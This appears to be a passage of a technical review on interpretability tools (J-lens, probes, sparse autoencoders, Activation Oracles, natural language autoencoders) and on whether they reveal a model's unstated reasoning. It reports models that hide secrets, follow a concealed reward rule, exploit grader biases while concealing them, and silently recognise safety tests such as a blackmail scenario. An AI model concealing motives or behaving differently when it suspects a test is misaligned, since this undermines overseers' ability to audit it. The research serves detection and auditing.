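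On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space contents harmed Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that Claude no longer has to keep intermediate results in the J-space once it has written them down. If so, a model that solves more problems without writing will have to hold more of its intermediate steps there. Those steps would be missing from the text, but researchers might be able to read them with a J-lens.

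### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens has vectors only for tokens in the model's vocabulary, and many concepts have no token of their own. "Photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". Nanda and two students found an exception in the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for short Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens often showed tokens meaning "what does this mean". When they pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model missed puns more often. For example, it took "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as advice about breakfast. English-language models may have a similar state but no single token through which the J-lens could show it. The finding is preliminary, and the team chose the test sentences because these tokens were prominent in them.

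Gurnee and colleagues built a partial remedy, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it, and averaged the activations at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for other words and corrected for how activations usually vary, which gave them a direction for the whole word. Replacing the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The template lens did about equally well on concepts of every length, whereas the J-lens did much worse on those of several tokens. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

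The vocabulary problem also means that the J-space probably understates what a model can put into words. If a concept has no single-token name, the method treats its representation as outside the J-space, even if the model could easily describe it in a phrase. Some of the 90% or more classed as unreportable may therefore be reportable. When the researchers extended the method to phrases, it accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, but they measured variance differently there, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

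J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. These layers may contain nothing that the model could report, or they may contain reportable content in a form that the lens can't read. To look for evidence that didn't depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed Claude mixtures of the embeddings of two country names. In the early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, where the J-lens readings start to make sense, it settled on one country or the other. Something therefore seems to change at that depth, but the result doesn't rule out reportable content in the earlier layers.

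A J-lens reading is also just a list. If it contains "Ana", "Ben" and "manager", it doesn't show whether Ana manages Ben or Ben manages Ana. Reasoning consists largely of such relations, so a list of the right concepts can still leave out a crucial step. The researchers also don't know what causes a piece of information to enter the J-space, so nobody can predict which facts a question will make reportable.

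### Disputes about the workspace

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to this theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared store that many processes in the brain can read. Whether the J-space should be called a global workspace is a separate question from whether a model can report its contents, but some of the criticism applies to both questions.

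The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some of Claude's representations are available for both report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a single system. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so it isn't surprising that many parts of the network respond to them. The representations might have little else in common, with some useful for arithmetic and others for stories. In that case, findings about whether a model can report one kind of reasoning might not apply to another.

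The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more dismissive. In the newsletter article *Anthropic’s Global Workvibes Theory*, he argues that the researchers dropped most of the requirements for a workspace beyond those that naturally accompany reportability. He also objects that the older logit lens captures much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries between groups of layers after seeing the data. The researchers acknowledge both points in their paper. Neither point undermines the experiments in which a swap changed what Claude said while its Spanish stayed fluent.

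### Replications on open models

Outsiders can't run the J-lens on Claude, but they can build one for any model whose weights are public. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, runs on a Mac with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The derivatives it computes agree with direct numerical estimates to within 1–2%. Nanda's team built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages, and a coding agent implemented the method fairly well from the paper alone.

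Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping J-lens vectors shifted Qwen's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. Telling Qwen to hold a concept in mind and dividing the layers into groups both worked moderately well. The lens also found the expected intermediate concepts when Qwen worked across languages or read a misspelled word. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes by the team or to a weaker model.

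On two-step factual questions, swapping the middle term changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" have related directions, a model can get from one to the other without a separate step, and swapping "France" partly acts as swapping "Paris". In Claude, a difference in depth counted against this explanation, but that difference was missing on some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined. The readings from Qwen are therefore weaker evidence of an unspoken intermediate step.

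Nanda's list of replicated experiments doesn't include the line-length test or the split between the J-space and the rest, the two experiments that matter most for what a model can report. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors such as "secrecy" and "democracy" this way and injecting each part separately. The model immediately reported the J-space part, but when it received the rest, it denied that anything was there. A decoder that describes activations in sentences still detected the unreported concept, which continued to influence the model's behaviour.

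## Tools that translate activations into labels and sentences

The J-lens lists single words, and it mostly misses whatever lies outside the J-space. Researchers read the rest with tools that they first have to train. A probe gives a score for one property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many features, which someone then has to label. A language decoder, such as the one that detected the unreported concept in Viswanath's experiment, writes sentences about the activation. Decoders can express the most, but they also take the most compute to run and can most easily produce claims that the activation doesn't support.

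### Probes

To build a probe for "this text is about spiders", a researcher records activations from texts that are about spiders and texts that are not, and labels each one. Training then adjusts a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

comes out near 1 for activations *h* from spider texts and near 0 for the others. If a new activation gives *w*·*h* = 3 and *b* is −1, then *p* is about 0.88.

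Barez and colleagues recount that, between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue many features of language that networks represent, including grammatical categories and sentence length. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label. But a probe trained to detect spiders may be detecting webs, and the model may not use the detected information at all. Probes also need labelled examples, so they can't find a step in a model's reasoning that nobody thought to look for.

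### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder for activations, the code usually has many more entries than the activation, but training keeps most of them at zero. Each entry *a* is the amount of one feature, and the rebuilt activation *ĥ* is a sum of the features' directions weighted by these entries, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

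In the standard version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the amounts, which cannot be negative:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + …)

Suppose the network could rebuild an activation perfectly with features that total 60, or with an error of 2 from features that total 20. If *λ* is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6 for the perfect version and 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 for the rougher one, so training pushes the network towards the rougher one.

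Training a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody was looking for. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that directions nobody can interpret could meet the training objective equally well. As with a transcoder's features, a person or another model has to label each feature afterwards and test how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other texts. A label can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, if the test texts contain no scorpions, the test can't distinguish a feature that responds only to spiders from one that responds to arachnids in general.

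Arora and colleagues found that researchers can describe a model's computation about as sparsely with its own neurons as with a learned set of directions, so the learned set may not always be necessary.

### From Patchscopes to Activation Oracles

Language decoders use a language model to describe activations in text. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher copies an activation from one run into a placeholder in a second prompt, and the model continues the text. If the second prompt asks what the placeholder refers to, and the activation represents a spider, the model may describe a spider. But the model was not trained to read its own middle-layer vectors this way, and often does it badly.

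Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do it. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about activations. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation *v* to the residual vector *r* at its placeholder, scaled to the same length as *r*:

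*r′* = *r* + ‖*r*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions hidden in a system prompt, such as "talk like a pirate". Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours on an H100 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

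The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another model followed instructions encoded in its prompt without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% on this test, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. These models had been trained to withhold their secrets, so the tests don't show that the models were unable to state them. Having the model complete a sentence that began "The secret is" also often worked. The oracle matched or beat such methods on only two of the three kinds of secret.

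In another test, the models had learned invented biographies, and the oracle had to name facts such as a person's favourite food from activations recorded on a prompt that gave only the person's name. The oracles for open models got about 14% right, up from 5% without training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%. The test shows that an oracle can read information that isn't in the text, but asking the open models directly worked much better, since they could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

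Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and use that text to answer. If it recovered "the animal that spins webs", it could infer "spider" itself, whether or not the original model had. The paper proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injection, but describes these as likely to solve only part of the problem.

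### Natural language autoencoders

Activation Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right answers for most of what a model computes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by judging a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

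A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two fine-tuned copies of the target model. The activation verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the scaled activation in place of one token's embedding. It generates four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens, without access to the original prompt or the target model's output. The activation reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned matrix and constant convert its final vector into a rebuilt activation.

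Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the description and AR(*z*) is what the reconstructor makes of it. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA gave an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

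The verbaliser writes nonsense if it starts as a plain copy of the target model, because the copy has never received a middle-layer vector as an embedding. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. This means the verbaliser first learns to imitate Claude's guesses about another model's thinking. After this training, the FVE was 0.3 to 0.4.

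The two copies then train together. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on the error. Gradients can't pass through sampled words, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The error doesn't penalise unreadable text, so a separate penalty for drifting from the verbaliser's initial style helps keep the text readable. In some early runs without the preparatory stage, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. In the final NLAs, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to depend on a code hidden in the wording.

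Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction of an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests with known answers. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 version went from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that training improves the descriptions, but not that the descriptions contain information that couldn't be inferred from the text.

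Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more useful description either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on the small open model Qwen3-8B and found that scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at mentioning plausible methods for mathematics problems and at conveying when a text was written.

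### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. One user had mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

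The model didn't state its guess that the user was Russian, but there is no evidence that it couldn't have. Such a guess is easy to put into words, and the researchers don't report asking the model about it. The model probably couldn't have reported the faulty data as the cause, but the NLA didn't reveal that cause either. The researchers inferred it and then searched the data.

In another case, the model used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and then returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. The model could surely have said that the tool's result differed from its own. It is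 less clear whether it could have reported that it attended more strongly to its own earlier result, since that is a fact about its method, like the parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59.

The researchers studied a toy example in which the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. To check the descriptions, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in one of them, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. This made odd answers much more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. The same method changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

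These interventions show that the states affect the output. Šekrst and Geld argue that the interventions don't show the state is a belief about rewards, since the model might respond to the added vector as it would to a new instruction. The effect is also fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service. In any case, the reward rule was in the prompt, so the model omitted something it could have quoted.

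### Unverbalised evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Some models write that they might be in a test. A model has unverbalised evaluation awareness if it internally represents being tested but its output doesn't mention it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

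To measure how common this was, the team took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a model grade their descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions that they had marked by hand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these rates:

| Transcripts | Share with signs of awareness in NLA descriptions |
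|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

The model expressed no suspicion in the destructive-coding test. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the text never mentioned a test.

The any-of-50 rule makes the percentages hard to interpret. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of showing awareness, about 26% of transcripts would count as aware. The method can also miss many aware transcripts. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own text did, because the random tokens rarely fell in the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

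Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. It was higher on evaluations than in real use. When they added a vector associated with being tested to the activations, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the vector. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

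Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. The steering check is also limited, because adding a vector for "this is a test" and then getting NLA output about tests mainly shows that the NLA can decode that vector. There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from real use without saying so, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

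These cases don't show that Opus 4.6 was unable to report its suspicion, since it voiced the same suspicion in other transcripts. A simple alternative to using an NLA would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA because the model could work out the answer afresh from the whole conversation, and because it might not be honest. Both are good reasons to want an outside tool, but they concern how far to trust the model's report, not whether it could give one.

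### Agents on the auditing benchmark

The NLA team also tested whether the tool helps an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the automated graders used in training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the target knew its odd habits exploited known grader biases.

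Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help because they had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased grader.

The advantage depended on which training data the agents could search. Agents that could search all of it also did better with an NLA, but those that could search only the part containing the fictitious study usually found the study quickly, and the NLA made no difference. The NLA helped agents find what connected the odd habits, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the habits themselves. Results also depended on the layer, as an NLA from just before the middle of the network produced terms for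 grader bias, while one from two-thirds of the way through did not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from a copy of the target, so its weights already held traces of the fictitious study. Some of the winning descriptions could have come from the verbaliser's memory instead of the activation. Either source reveals the motive, so the difference may not matter to an auditor, but it does matter for a claim about what the activation contained. The target had learned to conceal the motive, so this is another case of withholding.

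### A test of what a model cannot report

Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing for information that a model has but can't state. They chose three properties that help predict a text but that chat models probably don't learn to name: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen3-8B about each property in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

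Here Qwen3-8B was asked directly and had no reason to hide the answer, so it probably wasn't withholding it. The result is consistent with the model using an internal state that it doesn't draw on when it answers. However, the verbaliser had extra training, which began with descriptions written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have learned to draw conclusions that Qwen3-8B had not drawn. The test also covered properties of a text, not steps of reasoning. The gap may be specific to weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when given only the text.

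### Cost, reach and invention

The table compares the tools on a model the size of Gemma 3-4B. Its estimates are based on one multiplication per parameter for each token a decoder generates, a sparse autoencoder with 20,000 features, and a 20-token answer from the oracle. They exclude the computation needed to process the decoders' prompts.

| Tool | Training needs | Output | Multiplications per reading | Main risk |
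|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | A score | 2,560 | Detects something correlated with the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations only | Amounts of many features | 51 million | Wrong labels, missing features |
| Activation Oracle | Questions with known answers | An answer | 80 billion | A plausible guess prompted by the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and starter descriptions | Up to about 500 tokens of text | 2 trillion | Invented details and inferences |

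A probe takes so little computation that it can check every token a model produces, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the joint training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 hours of processor time. Developers may not have to repeat the training for every version of a model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned descendants of the model it was trained on.

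Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging activations over as many as 256 tokens before describing them. This works well for information that is present throughout a passage. When Qwen3-8B invented a result because a tool was broken, averaging over the invented passage made the invention easier to detect. But averaging made it harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one token. They also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it detect concepts injected early in the network.

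Even so, an NLA describes a state rather than the changes between states that make up reasoning. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would describe what a group of layers does to its input, but the work is at an early stage.

The lack of causes in the descriptions has practical effects. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and identified their causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma-3-27B misread what a piece of code did. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code in only one of 30 attempts. An agent then predicted from the transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation Oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions.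 The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

One explanation Bazzani and Mossing consider is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. In their test, none of their changes to the NLA made its descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, in which a linear probe could read from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and neither an Activation Oracle nor the logit lens conveyed much about its effect. The activations of those two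 models therefore did contain the information, and the probe recovered it because the researcher already knew what to test for.

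## How to tell recovered reasoning from invented reasoning

Suppose a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A decoder reads one of its activations and writes that the model identified a spider and recalled that spiders have eight legs. This counts as recovered reasoning only if four things are true:

- The activation contains the information that the animal is a spider.
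- The model used that information to produce "8".
- The decoder got "spider" from the activation and did not guess it from the prompt.
- The model worked out "spider" first and derived "eight" from it.

Each claim needs its own test, because a tool can be right about one and wrong about another.

### What an activation contains and what the model uses

A transformer's final vector normally identifies the whole prompt, so a sufficiently complex probe could learn to work out the animal on its own, even from a vector that encoded only the prompt's words.

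A control task, covered in a survey by Barez and colleagues, measures how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher assigns each word a fixed random label, A or B, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are unrelated to anything the model learned, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe identifies nouns with 95% accuracy and scores 90% on random labels, while a small probe scores 91% and 60%. The small probe is less accurate, but its selectivity is 31 points instead of 5, so its result is better evidence that the model represents nouns.

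A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the property. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from replies to unrelated requests. But the training and test data included activations from the same copies, so the probes may have learned to recognise each copy instead of its word. Testing the probes on new copies with the same secrets would show whether they had.

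Even a selective probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Amnesic probing tests this by removing that information and checking whether the output changes. Removal can also damage the model in general, so replacing the information is usually more convincing. If replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes its answer about leg count from 8 to 6, and random changes of the same size do not, the model probably used that representation.

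An intervention is still needed even when an activation has been reconstructed closely. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) edits a model's activations to imitate the effect of a user suggesting that somebody is in the wrong. Making the activations resemble those from a prompt with the real suggestion may not reproduce its effect on the output. Training the edit to match the output probabilities worked better. The same concern applies to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), because the part of a concept's representation that Claude used to report the concept was so small that a description could omit it and still score well on reconstruction.

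### Reading an activation or guessing from the text

Researchers call it text inversion when a decoder answers from a reconstruction of the prompt. To check whether a decoder could pass a test this way, they run a text-only baseline, in which a model answers the same questions from the text without any activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone. A decoder trained to answer questions about activations also scored 64%, and the untrained Patchscopes method scored 38%. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the prompts from Llama's activations, and ordinary Llama again averaged 64% when it read only these reconstructions.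 These questions therefore can't show whether the decoder recovered the prompt's text and answered from that, or read something deeper in the activations.

The team then designed a test in which guessing should fail. They trained target models on facts about invented people and asked decoders about those people. When each person's attributes fitted their name, the trained decoder identified the country of origin in 72% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when both names and attributes were fantasy. Even when the decoder was given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently answering from its own associations with the names.

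In the reverse test, a decoder that had learned about the fantasy people read activations from a model that had not. It named their favourite foods correctly 45% of the time. Guessing among ten or fewer foods explains part of this accuracy, but the target model's activations can't have contained the answers.

Newer decoders do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracles recovered facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that weren't in the input text, even though the oracles weren't trained on activations from fine-tuned models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tests a task closer to reasoning, explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered from the full text, but it is still low,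 and a stronger model might have done better from the text.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion or to the oracle's own knowledge, and finds that their answers are often too vague to disprove.

The choice of reader also matters because an auditor can use the baseline to answer two different questions. If Claude Opus 4.8 can infer a writer's native language from an essay, the auditor doesn't need a decoder to learn the language. But the auditor may want to know whether a weaker model had inferred it too, and Opus's success doesn't show that.

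This problem is especially serious for intermediate steps. Denamganaï uses questions such as "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", where the decoder must find the unstated step "iron". The test includes only questions that the model usually answers correctly without writing any steps, and neither the prompt nor the continuation names the missing step. A language model that reads only the prompt still does well, because it can work out the step itself. When a model reasons correctly, its steps are often the ones a competent reader would guess.

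A better test keeps the text fixed and varies the activation. If a researcher swaps "spider" for "ant" inside the model, a decoder that reads the activation should output "ant", while one that relies on the prompt should still output "spider". Bersia and Gaintseva ran a similar test by having their secret-keeping models write controlled, uninformative text. An ordinary oracle still recovered the secret word well from models that had learned to give hints, which is good evidence that it was reading the activations.

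Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four of the published NLA successes, including a case where Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus without its cause, and Opus could guess the cause every time. These cases therefore don't show that NLAs can find causes that nobody could have guessed from the behaviour, though the explanations may still be right and may have helped investigators who hadn't thought of them.

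### Checking individual claims in a description

Šekrst and Geld warn that a description can reconstruct an activation well and still be wrong about it. Denamganaï discusses an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA's training from implausible descriptions and another's from ordinary ones. The two reached almost the same reconstruction score, 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Even 7.6% is low, and the experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

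More training doesn't necessarily make descriptions more accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour during training, but also contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as their NLAs trained. Both results support assessing each claim separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does in an audit of 1,517 claims from a public NLA.

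Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a claim in a description is reliable. Claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. These trends held on average, and the deletion test was too noisy to settle whether any one claim was true.

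Bazzani and Mossing instead added a short final training stage that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made verifiable claims substantially more accurate. But when they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

All these checks use claims about the input text, because a grader can verify them against it. It is unknown whether a description that is accurate about the text is also accurate about the model's reasoning. A decoder could describe every sentence of a mathematics problem correctly and still make up an account of how the model solved it.

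### From a list of concepts to a chain of reasoning

Suppose a tool correctly finds "webs", "spider" and "eight", and the model uses all three. The tool would produce the same list whether the model derived "spider" from "webs" and then "eight" from "spider", or got "eight" directly from the familiar association between webs and eight-legged animals while also identifying the spider.

The order in which the concepts appear is only weak evidence of a link, since "spider" could appear at an earlier layer than "eight" even if neither depended on the other. Interventions can test the link directly. If "eight" depends on "spider", replacing "spider" with "ant" should change "eight" to "six", while replacing "eight" at a later layer should leave the earlier "spider" unchanged. If the model also uses a direct route to the answer, like the one from "Dallas" to "Austin", replacing the intermediate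 concept may change the answer only partly.

Five concepts in a known order have 10 possible links from an earlier concept to a later one. Each link may be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible diagrams, even before considering how strong each link is or whether two concepts must occur together to have an effect. For 36 + 59, a tool would have to show that the model computed the rough size and the last digit in parallel and then combined them. A list containing "about 92" and "ends in 5" would not be enough, because it would also fit a model that computed one from the other.

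Attribution graphs suggest such links, although they gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts their developers tried. Decoders rarely suggest such links. One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests checks whether an NLA description mentions a plausible technique for a mathematics problem that the model answered without writing any steps. A description can pass by naming "Vieta's formula", which relates an equation's solutions to its coefficients, even if the model never used the formula. The test is a reasonable way to compare NLAs, but passing it doesn't show that the description recovered a calculation.

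### Models with a known hidden fact or habit

To score a tool, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. They often create these by fine-tuning a model to have a secret or an odd habit, and call the result a model organism. Bersia and Gaintseva made 20 of these models, using five secret words, two ways of keeping the secret, and two training mixtures. An ordinary oracle named the exact word 93% of the time when models trained to give hints were giving them, but it did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the secret.

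*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the same idea to whether a model represents being tested. The researchers ask an oracle whether the model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. They ask with the two options in both orders so that any preference the oracle has for the last one mentioned cancels out.

These models may make the task too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject affects a model's activations even on unrelated text. The researchers compared activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model produced text like its fine-tuning data. So an auditor can discover a secret about moons from an unrelated prompt.

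Karvonen and colleagues argue that this explains why decoders do well on secret-keeping models but gave no advantage in their own study of naturally occurring behaviours. With a planted secret, an investigator can look for any concept that is absent from the prompt. But when Gemma misread a function because two of its parameters were named "max" and "min", the cause was already in the prompt. The investigator had to establish that those names mattered more than anything else in it, and the tools seldom showed this.

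Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning can make a secret less conspicuous, and Bersia and Gaintseva tried this with half of their models. Karvonen and colleagues instead found natural behaviours and identified their causes by editing the prompt. Their method reliably shows which edits change the behaviour, but it covers only causes that editing the text can remove. Both approaches also leave the intermediate steps unknown. A researcher may know that a model's secret is "moon" without knowing how the model used the word to choose a particular hint.

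### False alarms when the state is rare

A tool that does well on a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 transcripts, and in 5% of them the model had some hidden state, such as a suspicion that it was being tested. The tool catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, the results would be:

| Transcripts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
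|---|---|---|---|
| State present | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| State absent | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of 92.5 flags, or 49%, are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of transcripts with the state, *d* the share of those that the tool catches, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

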